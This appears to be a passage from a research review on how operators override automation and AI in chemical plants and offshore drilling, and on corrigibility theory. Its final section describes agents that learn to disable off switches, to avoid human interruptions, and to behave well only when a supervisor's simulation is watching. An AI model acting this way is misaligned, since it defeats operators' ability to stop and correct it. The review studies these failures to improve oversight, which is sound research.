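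Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment tested aNplant fault rather than a failure of the automation. A valve in the simulated plant did not close, but the procedure system kept working, and they argue that a working aid should not make people worse at handling a plant fault. They also criticise the awareness test because it asked operators which measurements mattered, not what the current values were. The crews' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems at higher levels of automation.

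The experiment had eight crews in each condition. If eight crews each try two levels, a simple paired test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. Finding no effect on failures is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

The objection about the valve seems right, but the experiment is still relevant to plants, where equipment breaks while the automation is working. It suggests that automation does not necessarily weaken a trained crew's response to such faults. It provides much less evidence about how crews respond when the controller itself is wrong.

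Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt the laboratory results for a broader reason. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so findings from simple tasks may not carry over. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, offer some evidence against this view, having confirmed some of the laboratory findings with experts in a realistic simulation with three levels of automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the findings hold in real workplaces.

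### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They analysed data from 87 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups. The first group had ordinary alarms, the second had prioritised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed recovery steps.

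Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain how the AI worked. Experts supplied a model of possible faults and their causes, and the program chose the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{h}U(a,h)\,P(h\mid\epsilon)$$

Here $h$ is a possible fault, $\epsilon$ is the evidence from the plant, and $U(a,h)$ is how good action $a$ would be if $h$ were the real fault. A reinforcement-learning agent then suggested an exact setting. If the real fault is not on the list of possible faults, the formula still produces a best action, but for the wrong fault.

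In two scenarios, the pressure control or the nitrogen supply of a methanol tank failed. Participants with the AI switched the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual and restored the pressure sooner than those who had only the procedures and prioritised alarms. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. In the third scenario, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor during an alarm flood, and the AI did not significantly affect how fast people took over or how the run ended. The rate of outright failure did not differ significantly in any scenario.

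Simply prioritising the alarms seemed to help more in the flood, where it reduced errors compared with ordinary alarms (p = 0.034). That result needs repeating, because Amazu and colleagues ran about 30 tests for each pair of groups, enough for one or two to come out significant by chance.

Abbas and colleagues analysed 47 participants from what appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. On average across all three scenarios, people with the AI were faster and found the task easier, but had lower awareness and overall performance. The lower awareness contradicts the paper's abstract, which says awareness increased. Eye tracking showed that people with the AI looked at its suggestion more than at the written procedure.

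This could be an early sign of automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. The experiment could not test whether participants would follow wrong advice, because the researchers treated the AI's suggestions as optimal and judged participants partly by how closely they followed them. The experiment is good evidence that correct advice speeds up a novice in a simple upset. To assess correctability, researchers also need to know how often people reject bad advice. The NASA report *Automation* notes that industries introduced decision aids to reduce human error, but when people follow an aid without checking it, the aid's errors can replace their own.

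### How long a takeover takes

Switching a valve to manual only starts a takeover. Drivers who took the wheel back from automation needed another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving, and plant operators have far more to understand than drivers do.

Johnsen and Park (2025) write in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that people can take 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. They drew on literature, interviews and accident cases rather than a timed experiment, so the figure is best used as a rough planning value. Ten minutes would be fast enough for the upset in Alhazmi's simulated plant, where the reactor took about four hours to reach its pressure limit, but far too slow for a large kick, which can bring hundreds of barrels into a well in five minutes.

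Designers can use the time operators need to respond to decide how early a warning must come. If damage becomes permanent 25 minutes after a fault begins, and the process takes 5 minutes to respond to a correction, the warning has to come within the first 10 minutes to leave the operator 10 minutes to act. If no sensor can detect the fault that early, an operator is not a realistic safeguard against it.

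### Evidence for the proposed remedies

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Unused skills fade, so the suggestion is sensible, but the meta-analysis cannot confirm it because none of its 18 experiments trained people on automation failures beforehand.

In some plants, manual practice would sacrifice little of the saving from automation. If operators at Yokkaichi ran the column by hand for one hour in every twelve, the 40 per cent steam saving would fall to about 37 per cent. This would maintain their valve skills but not prepare them for faults, because they would practise while the column was running normally. A simulator can reproduce faults, but only those that somebody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses.

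Intermediate automation, where people keep part of the task, has more direct support. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014) describes a simulated weapons task in which the computer found and identified targets. People who kept the final decision to fire responded faster on a monitoring task than people working with full automation.

The meta-analysis suggests that automation should stop short of choosing the action. Losses after a failure were much more consistent when automation went beyond analysing the situation and began to choose the action, with an average τ of −0.90, although this figure comes from only two experiments. If the result holds up, it is a reason for caution about advisory mode, where the AI already chooses the action. A display that gave a diagnosis and left the operator to choose the setting would keep people more involved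 but make decisions slower.

There is little evidence so far that better displays help. Wickens and the other meta-analysts found no sign that clearer displays of the automation reduced the losses, although they had too few experiments to rule out a benefit. In the formaldehyde plant, moving procedures from paper to the screen made people respond faster in the simplest scenario but had little effect in the alarm flood. Bainbridge also suggested that a display that makes everything obvious may teach people less about the plant, because they remember what they have had to think about.

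An early warning helps only if people have attention to spare for it. The AI in the formaldehyde plant gave an early warning that seemed to help in the two scenarios without a flood of alarms. But the warning arrived with a diagnosis and instructions, so the experiment cannot show which of them made people faster. Comparing the full system with a version that gave only the warning would show how much the warning alone helped. Abbas and colleagues describe a decision aid for nuclear plants that reduced both errors and decision time by 25 per cent in a test with 32 graduate students. That is encouraging for trainees, but experienced operators may gain less.

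### What a short task leaves out

The scenarios in the formaldehyde plant lasted 15 to 18 minutes, and the tank faults began after one minute. By contrast, an operator who works 180 twelve-hour shifts a year and has to take over once in that year works 2,160 hours for one takeover. People in an experiment also know that something is about to go wrong. *Challenges and emerging practices in design of automation* (Vatn, Johnsen and Saghafian, 2023) cites ferry operators who became bored and complacent when automated navigation gave them a backup role. Such boredom and complacency are hard to reproduce in a 15-minute experiment.

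Rare errors are equally hard to study. If one in 200 of an AI's recommendations is wrong, a participant who receives three has a 98.5 per cent chance of seeing no errors. Researchers can plant more errors, but then participants learn to distrust the system, as Bainbridge warned, and no longer behave like operators who have seen it work for years. Longer studies would help, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people use an algorithm's advice repeatedly.

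Real operators know their plant, work with colleagues and have often seen a similar upset before, so they may recover from faults that students in a laboratory experiment cannot. But experiments probably overstate how readily people would stop a real plant, because nobody has to justify shutting down a simulated one.

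## Interviews and incident registers: what operators override and what goes unrecorded

People on real rigs and in real plants override automation for several reasons, and the automation is often not at fault. Some of the best evidence comes from Norway, where the offshore safety regulator asked the research institute SINTEF which faults people report in automated drilling systems. For that study, Ottermo and colleagues held nine group interviews in 2021 with 37 people from oil companies, drilling companies and equipment suppliers, then a half-day workshop with eight industry representatives. The study covered automated drilling systems in general, not AI in particular.

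Interviews can show what kinds of events happen, but not how often. People interviewed in front of colleagues may also leave out whatever reflects badly on them.

### What crews switch off

The clearest examples involve anti-collision systems, which stop the machines on a drill floor from hitting each other. Interviewees said that crews override them when a sensor fails, or when the limits leave the machines too little room to work. An override may be the only way to move a machine clear after a sensor fails, but overriding can become routine when the limits are too tight. Havtil's *Equinor Njord A drilling equipment and the working environment* reports that a 2025 audit of an offshore platform found no risk assessment of the requirements for its pipe-handling anti-collision system. Without one, a company cannot easily tell whether crews override the system because its limits are too strict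 or because they are in a hurry.

Some functions are off by accident. Someone disables one for maintenance and forgets to turn it back on, and the next driller assumes it will activate when needed.

Companies told SINTEF that they typically record such events. But when the researchers asked what people rarely or never report, the answers included overrides and crews' decisions to avoid functions that tend to cause stoppages and error messages. A likely explanation for this apparent contradiction is that some overrides are planned. Working around a known fault requires a safe job analysis, a documented review of the hazards before the work starts, whereas a driller can press a button to get past an error message without leaving a record. Ottermo and colleagues add that these unreported overrides can remove safety barriers built into the software, and that the industry often regards them as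 improper use, which gives people a reason not to report them.

A second set of interviews, with 27 professionals about two drilling-automation projects, helps explain why crews avoid some functions (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023, *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*). Crews had switched off or left unused some systems that were fully adequate, partly because they did not understand what the systems were doing or how they calculated it. Each supplier's screens followed a different logic, and new systems brought what interviewees called "too many alarms". Some suppliers said that nobody would need training once the robots arrived. On an earlier project, a crew refused to use a pipe-handling robot at all, and the company sent it back to shore.

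These interviews were part of a larger project for the regulator. *Automation and autonomous systems*, the project report by Johnsen, Holen and colleagues, found that automation had generally succeeded where companies introduced it gradually, in well-defined areas and together with its users. One of the two drilling projects had a full-scale test site where crews could practise taking over by hand.

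Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) covers the rig Askepott, which used a drilling control system called Novos. Workers and supervisors told inspectors that they switched to manual when they doubted the system was working properly or when it was too slow to meet their performance targets, so the rig changed modes often. Staff had little awareness of the risks of changing mode. The risk assessments left these risks out, and the drilling company had cancelled a planned measure to deal with them. Returning to automatic could be difficult after some failures.

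Crews do not always switch to manual so readily. *Oppfølging av automatiserte operasjoner* (Teigen, 2024), a presentation by one of the regulator's engineers, summarises audits of Askepott and another rig working for Equinor. It reports a high threshold for going to manual, because automatic operation was the starting point wherever possible. Teigen does not say which rig this describes. The crews may have differed, or the same crew may have switched freely to save time but hesitated in other operations.

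### Four acts that look alike in a log

A control system's log may show only that a function went from automatic to manual at 14:05. That entry could refer to any of four actions, each of which calls for a different response.

| What the person does | Example | What probably needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a wrong action | A driller closes the well after the choke opens on a false reading | The sensor or the controller |
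| Avoids a nuisance | A crew leaves off a function that keeps stopping the work | The function's limits, or the crew's training |
| Bypasses protection to keep producing | Staff disable an interlock that blocks a feed | The equipment or target that made the bypass attractive |
| Forgets to restore a function | A function stays off after maintenance | The procedure for returning equipment to service |

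Designers hope human supervisors will make corrections like the one on the Mærsk Gallant. Of the four, only a correction reliably points to an error by the automation.

Nuisance is probably much more common, judging by ordinary control loops. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) quotes a 2015 estimate that about 30 per cent of the loops in a typical plant run in manual, 15 per cent have an output outside its range, 30 per cent make the process more variable and only 25 per cent improve it. ISA, a society of automation engineers, cites the same figure for loops in manual from a source published before 2001. Either little changed between the two or people have been repeating one old number, so the figure is best treated as a rule of thumb.

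Operators often have good reason to prefer manual control. Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* reports, from Honeywell's experience, that many industrial controllers work very poorly. But a British government programme concluded in 2001 that running loops by hand was a primary source of operating losses.

An AI agent that works by changing setpoints also cannot control a loop in manual, because the loop does not respond to setpoint changes. If an agent relied on ten loops and each had an independent 30 per cent chance of being in manual, all ten would respond only about 3 per cent of the time ($0.7^{10}\approx0.03$). A company would normally get those loops working in automatic before installing the agent. It would then have to keep them in automatic, and the agent would need to receive each loop's mode along with its measurements.

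Bypassing protection is less common but much more dangerous. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated one such case, which did not involve AI, at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia. An interlock was supposed to keep methomyl, a pesticide that releases heat as it decomposes, out of a treatment vessel until the solvent inside was hot enough to break it down at a controlled rate. The vessel's heater had trouble reaching that temperature, so operators had become used to bypassing the interlock and letting the reaction supply the rest of the heat. In August 2008 they bypassed it again while restarting the unit with a new control system. This time the vessel did not contain the hot, clean solvent it should have, so methomyl built up and the reaction ran out of control. The vessel exploded, killing two workers.

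A stronger heater would have removed the reason for the bypass. Every earlier start-up that went well had also made the bypass look safer than it was.

Some automated drilling systems limit how fast the crew can pull pipe out of the hole, to protect the pressure in the well. The software repeatedly applies and lifts the limit, which the driller feels as jerks in the pipe. Some drillers told SINTEF's researchers that they don't mind this, while others prefer full control. A driller who switches the limit off may only want to stop the jerking, but this also removes a safeguard for the well. A useful record of an override therefore needs to include both the reason for it and the protections it removed.

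Forgetting is the easiest of the four to prevent with software. A system could display every disabled function at the start of each shift, or require operators to reconfirm every few hours that a function should stay off. *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations* (Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues, 2025), a review of nine studies from the petroleum industry, describes a related design in which the system saves the starting point when an operator leaves normal operation to investigate something, and makes it easy to return.

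### Why overrides leave so few records

Drilling companies are most systematic about recording downtime and which supplier's equipment caused it. An override that keeps the rig running causes no downtime and may prevent some, so it does not trigger a downtime report.

Interviewees told Ottermo and colleagues that people settle some problems by phone and never write them down. Some reports reflect pressure to shift responsibility and cost to another company. Reports that reach a database can be hard to use. At one Norwegian offshore facility, staff classified the type of failure as "other" or "unknown" in more than half of the notifications over six months.

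Some rigs have a recorder that logs commands, alarms and screens, with a button for the driller to press when something seems wrong. Pressing it emails the people responsible, but no formal rule requires them to follow up. This is a pity, because an engineer looking for a subtle fault in a controller would need the driller's vague suspicion stored alongside the full data.

Suppliers do count the opposite kind of intervention, in which the automation acts to prevent an incident, and they report these daily to the oil company. One supplier had recorded up to 300 from January to April 2021, or about 2.5 a day. These statistics are good evidence for the automation, but they leave out how often people correct things by hand before anyone detects a deviation. Interviewees wanted to record those corrections too, though some companies still pass on such information only by word of mouth.

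Model errors are especially likely to go unrecorded. Ottermo and colleagues give an example in which a rig's digital twin, a running simulation of the well, does not match the measured volume of mud. The crew, the supervisor and the supplier discuss whether fluid is entering the well. If they decide that the model was probably inaccurate, they carry on, watch closely and probably don't report the mismatch. The example is based on the researchers' experience rather than on an interview. The crew's response is sensible on the day, but the next crew to use the model would not learn that it had been wrong.

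The amount of information lost this way is uncertain. SINTEF's report quotes an estimate of 50 to 100 near misses for every accident and perhaps 100 errors for every near miss, or up to 10,000 errors per accident. The ratio surely varies between industries, but even a much lower one would mean accident reports contain a tiny share of the available lessons.

Giving drillers more forms would be a poor remedy because they already have a heavy workload, as Havtil notes. SINTEF therefore went on to study automatic reporting. A computer can record the time of an override, the controller's last commands and the state of the process. The driller would only need to add the reason, perhaps from a list of four or five, once the situation is under control.

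### What a low override rate can mean

Suppose a company has good records and finds that operators override its AI eight times a year. The number of overrides in a year is roughly

$$R = E\,d\,s + F$$

where $E$ is the number of wrong actions the controller takes, $d$ is the share that operators notice, $s$ is the share of those that they stop, and $F$ is the number of times they override an action that was right.

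At two hypothetical plants, operators never override a correct action. At the first, the controller makes 10 errors a year, and operators notice 90 per cent of them and stop 90 per cent of those. At the second, the controller makes 100 errors a year, and operators notice 20 per cent of them and stop 40 per cent of those. Both plants record about eight overrides a year, but the first has about two uncorrected errors a year and the second has 92.

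Misplaced trust lowers $d$, because people stop checking. Lost skill can lower both $d$ and $s$, since operators may not recognise a bad move or feel able to do better. A rate that falls from 40 to 8 over time could therefore result from a better controller, operators who have stopped checking, or new staff who never learned to run the process without the controller. A high rate could result from a poor controller or a large $F$, as when crews switched off drilling systems that were adequate.

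An independent review of the logs would help. Engineers who had not been on shift could go through a sample of the controller's actions, with the benefit of knowing what happened next, and mark the wrong ones. Ecologists use a method for counting animals that would then give an estimate of the total. If operators stopped $n_1$ wrong actions in the sample, the reviewers found $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

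$$\hat E=\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

With 12 errors stopped by operators, 20 found by reviewers and 6 on both lists, the estimated total is 40, of which operators stopped 30 per cent. The method assumes that the two groups find errors independently, but both will tend to find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones. The true total is therefore probably higher. An override also changes what happens next, which makes it harder for reviewers to judge whether the original action would have done harm.

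If the review finds few missed errors, the automation really is good, at least in the conditions sampled. If it finds many, simulator sessions can help show whether operators trust the automation too much or lack skill. Operators who handle a fault well when they run the process themselves, but miss the same fault when the automation is on, are trusting it too much. Those who struggle in both cases lack the skill. Some may notice the fault and know what to do but phone a manager first, as operators did before using the stop function at ENEOS Materials. They need clearer authority, and more training would not help them much.

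Companies would have to repeat these sessions every year or so, because a crew that passes soon after installation still has its old skills.

### No AI incidents on record

Basic records of AI incidents in the Norwegian petroleum industry do not exist. In 2025 Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* stated that the regulator had received no reports of AI incidents and had seen no systematic reporting within companies. It also stated that there were no criteria for reporting such incidents and that nobody had investigated one. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), the paper by Havtil staff on which the statement is based, extends the last point to the industry worldwide. Bergh (2025) repeated it to offshore regulators from other countries that autumn.

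The simplest explanation would be that AI has not caused any incidents. Most of the industry's AI systems only support decisions, and people still supervise those with more direct control. But an empty register is weak evidence when few incidents would reach it. If each incident has a probability $q$ of being reported, the chance that $N$ independent incidents produce no reports at all is

$$(1-q)^N$$

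If 20 incidents had occurred and each had a 5 per cent chance of being reported, there would be a 36 per cent chance of an empty register. If the chance of reporting each incident were 50 per cent, an empty register would be almost impossible.

$q$ is probably low. According to Lootz and colleagues, suppliers do not always tell buyers what digital solution they are using or when they change it. A company that doesn't know its software contains a learned model cannot report an incident as AI-related. Without a definition of an AI-related incident, it is also unclear whether a bad recommendation that a driller ignored would count as one.

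The same paper reports that many managers and developers relied instead on human oversight, telling the regulator that their systems would be safe because a person would always be there to notice a problem and intervene. Many of them seemed unaware of the research on how poorly people monitor automation. Havtil calls this overconfidence in human monitoring.

Askepott shows how that confidence can be misplaced. The crew were supposed to watch the automation and step in, but some applications from other suppliers had no access to the Novos alarm system. When one of these had a fault, the driller depended on a phone call from the onshore operations centre. Some workers said they had lost their "feel" for the well, or found it harder to "remember" it, since they began monitoring the work more than doing it.

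Havtil does not appear to have published reporting criteria or a first AI incident in 2026. Its October 2025 workshop on learning from incidents was about using AI to analyse them. Havtil's *Can artificial intelligence help improve learning from incidents* notes that the most useful information is in companies' internal reports, scattered across organisations and departments. AI might well help search these reports, but it cannot find overrides that were never recorded.

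The missing records already affect decisions about ordinary automation. When Havtil audited the oil company Vår Energi in December 2025, the company regarded Novos as proven technology that the industry had used since 2017. Havtil found that this judgement rested on the suppliers' own assessments and on positive experience in the industry. According to Havtil's *Order to Equinor technology development and use of digital well planning* (2025), Equinor had told the regulator three months earlier that it still rated Novos only "ready for first use", although several of its rigs had it. A shared record of failures and overrides would have given both companies better evidence for their ratings. Havtil has since ordered both to show that the technology meets the safety requirements.

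### Industries that count failures

Commercial aviation shows that better records are possible. Each aircraft records data throughout the flight. As Ottermo and colleagues describe, an outside company then analyses the data and reports deviations to the airline at three levels of seriousness. A minor deviation may lead only to an automatic email to the pilot. The system does not depend on a busy pilot deciding that something is worth reporting. NASA also runs a voluntary reporting system for people in different parts of aviation, whose reports can include the reasons for an event, which flight data lack.

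Merchant shipping has less automatic detection, and Norwegian companies report a technical fault to the authorities only if it was an important cause of an accident. Ships and rigs that hold their position by computer are an exception. The International Marine Contractors Association has collected voluntary reports of failures and near-failures of these positioning systems for decades, and it publishes them without naming the vessels. This reporting scheme would be a good model for drilling because it includes events that did no damage and many of the same companies already take part.

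Carmakers receive operating data from their vehicles over the air, but the Norwegian authorities have no access to it. California, by contrast, for years required companies testing self-driving cars with a safety driver to report how often the automation disengaged or the driver took over, along with the cause and the distance driven. Takeover rates can be compared only if the distance is known. For a plant, the equivalent would be hours in closed-loop mode, preferably with upsets and start-ups counted separately from steady running.

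The Californian figures were still hard to compare because companies drove on different roads and did not all count the same events. Publishing them also gave companies an incentive to lower their takeover rates, which they could do by improving their software or by encouraging drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. Waiting may do no harm on a test track, but a kick in a well keeps growing until somebody acts, so it would be better to accept a higher override rate there and leave it out of performance targets.

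## Theory: correcting an agent when stopping is also an action

A company that rewards crews for fewer overrides may get crews that wait too long to intervene. Similarly, an agent that loses reward when overridden during training may learn to avoid overrides without becoming safer. AI theorists have studied this problem since the mid-2010s, mostly with simple mathematical models in which a person can switch an agent off. In many of these models, switching off is harmless, but in a plant or a well it often isn't.

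### What corrigibility requires

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it goes along with corrections its makers think necessary, even when its goals give it reason to resist. It must at least tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate the people making those attempts. It should repair a broken stop button or report the fault. Any new program it creates must be as easy to correct as the original.

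Corrigibility is a property of the agent alone, whereas correctability also depends on people, equipment and time. Even if an agent is perfectly corrigible, operators can notice its mistake too late to correct it.

An agent that picks the action with the highest expected score will usually score more if it keeps running. One possible remedy is to reward it for shutting down, and Soares and colleagues prove that the size of this reward matters. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and there is a 50 per cent chance that operators press the stop button. The agent can interfere to change that chance to 10 or 90 per cent, but interfering lowers the value of normal operation to 9. Its expected scores are as follows.

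| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If an agent receives a small reward when someone presses its stop button, it scores highest by preventing the press. If the reward is large, it scores highest by provoking the press, perhaps by misbehaving. When the reward matches the value of normal operation, the agent scores highest by leaving the button alone.

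A method called utility indifference keeps the two values equal by adjusting the shutdown reward as circumstances change. Soares and colleagues illustrate a serious flaw in it with an imagined agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Because the adjustment compensates the agent for any loss at shutdown, the agent would not give up even a tiny amount of utility to make the machines obey a stop command.

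The method also distorts how the agent treats bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds a device that presses its own stop button on tails, it values the toss at 10, because the method scores a plan only by the cases where the button isn't pressed.

Soares and colleagues also ask what "shut down" should mean for an agent running heavy machinery, since stopping immediately could endanger people nearby. They leave the question open, but engineers in a plant have to define the safe state before a reward for shutting down can be useful.

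### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models an agent that is unsure what people want. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the action or switches the agent off. The action is worth $U$ to that person, an amount the agent does not know, and switching off is worth 0.

A perfect operator allows the action only when $U$ is positive. Waiting is therefore never worse than the agent's own best choice:

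$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 40 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.9\times10-0.1\times40=5$. A perfect operator would block only the harmful cases, so deferring to one has an expected value of 9.

Real operators make mistakes. If they judge wrongly with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

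$$0.9(1-e)\times10-0.1e\times40=9-13e$$

This beats acting only when $e$ is below about 0.31. A late stop counts as an error because the harmful action goes ahead anyway. Lateness affects only harmful actions, so if it were the operators' only mistake, deferring would be worth $9-4e$, which never falls below 5, the value of acting. In this model, late stops can remove the benefit of supervision, but supervision can be worse than none only if operators also stop the agent needlessly.

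The result also depends on stopping being free. If each stop costs $s$, deferring is worth

$$9-13e-s\,(0.1+0.8e)$$

where the bracket is the probability that the operator stops the agent, rightly or wrongly. With $s=20$, the operator's error rate has to be below about 7 per cent instead of 31. With $s=40$, stopping does as much damage as the harmful action, and deferring gains nothing even if the operator is perfect. Switching off a choke controller while the mud pumps are stopped could be a case like this. Waiting for an answer can also be expensive. In the original example, a delay that cost more than 4 would cancel the whole benefit of asking.

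Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, an operator allows an action with probability

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, and a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta=10$, the operator would wrongly stop the good action 27 per cent of the time but allow the harmful one only 2 per cent of the time. The pipeline spill at Marshall is a counterexample to this pattern of fewer mistakes at higher stakes. Staff there restarted the ruptured line twice, despite the enormous stakes, because the harm was out of sight. Mistakes probably depend more on how well people can see the harm than on how large it is.

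Deferring to a person is worthwhile when an agent is uncertain about the value of its action. If the agent is sure that its action is worth 10, any chance that a person will wrongly stop it makes deferring look worse than acting. Sometimes the agent would be right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a reinforcement-learning agent with a fixed reward cannot represent the possibility that the reward is wrong, so this reason for deferring does not apply to it.

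The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, an assistant has a program for deleting files. The assistant can see whether the program was written for the old or the new version of the user's operating system, but only the user knows which version is running. Running the old program is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Running the new program is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

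If the assistant always asks, the user's best rule is to allow the program only on the new system, for an average of 1. If it runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average rises to 1.75. So even a helpful agent working with a rational person sometimes does better by not asking. Giving the person more information can make it best for the agent to ask less.

An agent that reads dozens of sensors has information that an operator watching a few screens lacks. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it observes, the person can safely make every decision. This result is little help during an alarm flood, because operators already have more information than they can use.

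*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) proposes what it calls the first complete formal solution to corrigibility. The agent has five goals in strict order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large side effects, and do the task. Success at the task can never outweigh a failure on any of the other four.

In the one-step version, this agent always waits for approval, which puts it permanently in advisory mode. That would suit the slow column at Yokkaichi, but not a steering tool that corrects its course faster than anyone could approve. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. The proof that it will be beneficial assumes that the operator stops the agent whenever stopping has the better expected result, and that shutdown does no harm on average. Accidents in plants and wells often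 happen because one of those conditions fails.

### Learning from interruptions

While the off-switch game concerns a single decision, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* studies agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets from fetching boxes, so it learns to stay inside, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

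An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. Some common algorithms already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a score $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and after every step they move that score towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

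As before, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount. Q-learning uses the best available next action, regardless of which action was taken, while Sarsa uses the action that was taken, even if an operator chose it.

Suppose that in one state, cutting the steam is worth 10 and leaving it alone is worth 6, and operators override half of the cuts. Q-learning values the state at 10. Sarsa values it at 8, the average of the two outcomes. If the agent could instead go to a state worth 9, Sarsa would learn to go there, avoiding the conditions in which operators step in. Q-learning would still prefer the first state, because its estimate ignores the overrides. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by updating it with the next action the agent's own policy would have chosen, rather than the one the operator imposed.

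Their proof for Q-learning holds only in the long run. The agent has to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions cannot be certain from the start. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible actions. Engineers can meet that condition in a simulator by resetting it, but they cannot reset a real plant after a vessel ruptures.

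*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compared four algorithms in small simulated worlds. In one, the agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random.

| Algorithm | Disables its off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
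| Sarsa with the repair | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm did well on both tests. The learning rule cannot distinguish an override from drunkenness, because in both cases the action taken differs from the one the agent commanded. A learning rule that ignores overrides will therefore also ignore damage to the agent's own equipment, such as a valve that has begun to stick.

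Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward. In a further experiment, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting the agent do a real task, and intervened if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. The algorithm kept these policies because they earned the most reward, without planning any deception. The result depended on the policy being able to distinguish the simulation from the real task, which might also be possible at a plant if the simulator's readings were cleaner than the real ones.

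These results matter to a company that retrains an agent on plant data containing operators' takeovers. Q-learning can learn from an override without learning to avoid it if the log records the valve's actual movement. If the log records only the agent's command, the operator's correction looks like the plant's response to that command, and even Q-learning will adapt to the correction.

Like Q-learning's update rule, the one Cui gives for the algorithm behind the Yokkaichi agent does not depend on which action followed. It may therefore ignore overrides too, although Orseau and Armstrong's proof does not cover it.

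Deleting the takeovers from the data does not solve the problem. If a setting leads to trouble one time in ten and operators step in every time, the setting would appear never to fail in the remaining data.

Companies may not want an agent to ignore overrides completely, since many contain useful information about its mistakes. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robotics paper, describes systems that store people's corrections as examples to learn from. *MILE* (2025) describes other systems that add a penalty for each intervention or give a negative reward wherever one occurred.

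An agent penalised for being stopped can learn to avoid the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to land under a supervisor that stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. When the training also kept the agent close to its earlier policy, which contained some knowledge of the task, it learned to land. Delaying the stops made training only to avoid them work less well, because the agent could no longer link each stop to the action that caused it. The supervisors were programs, so the experiments do not show how human operators' stops would affect learning.

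A penalty on overrides rewards an agent in a plant equally for making fewer errors and for making errors that operators are less likely to notice, such as a slow drift in a level, because either could lower the number of overrides.

### Avoiding actions that cannot be undone

If a correction may come too late, it makes sense to keep the agent from taking irreversible actions. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but each has a weakness that matters in plants and wells.

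The oldest idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that keeping an option open has a value of its own when development is permanent and its benefits are uncertain. The OECD defines this quasi-option value as the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible commitment. For an all-or-nothing choice, it is

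$$\mathbb{E}[\max(B,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[B],\,0)$$

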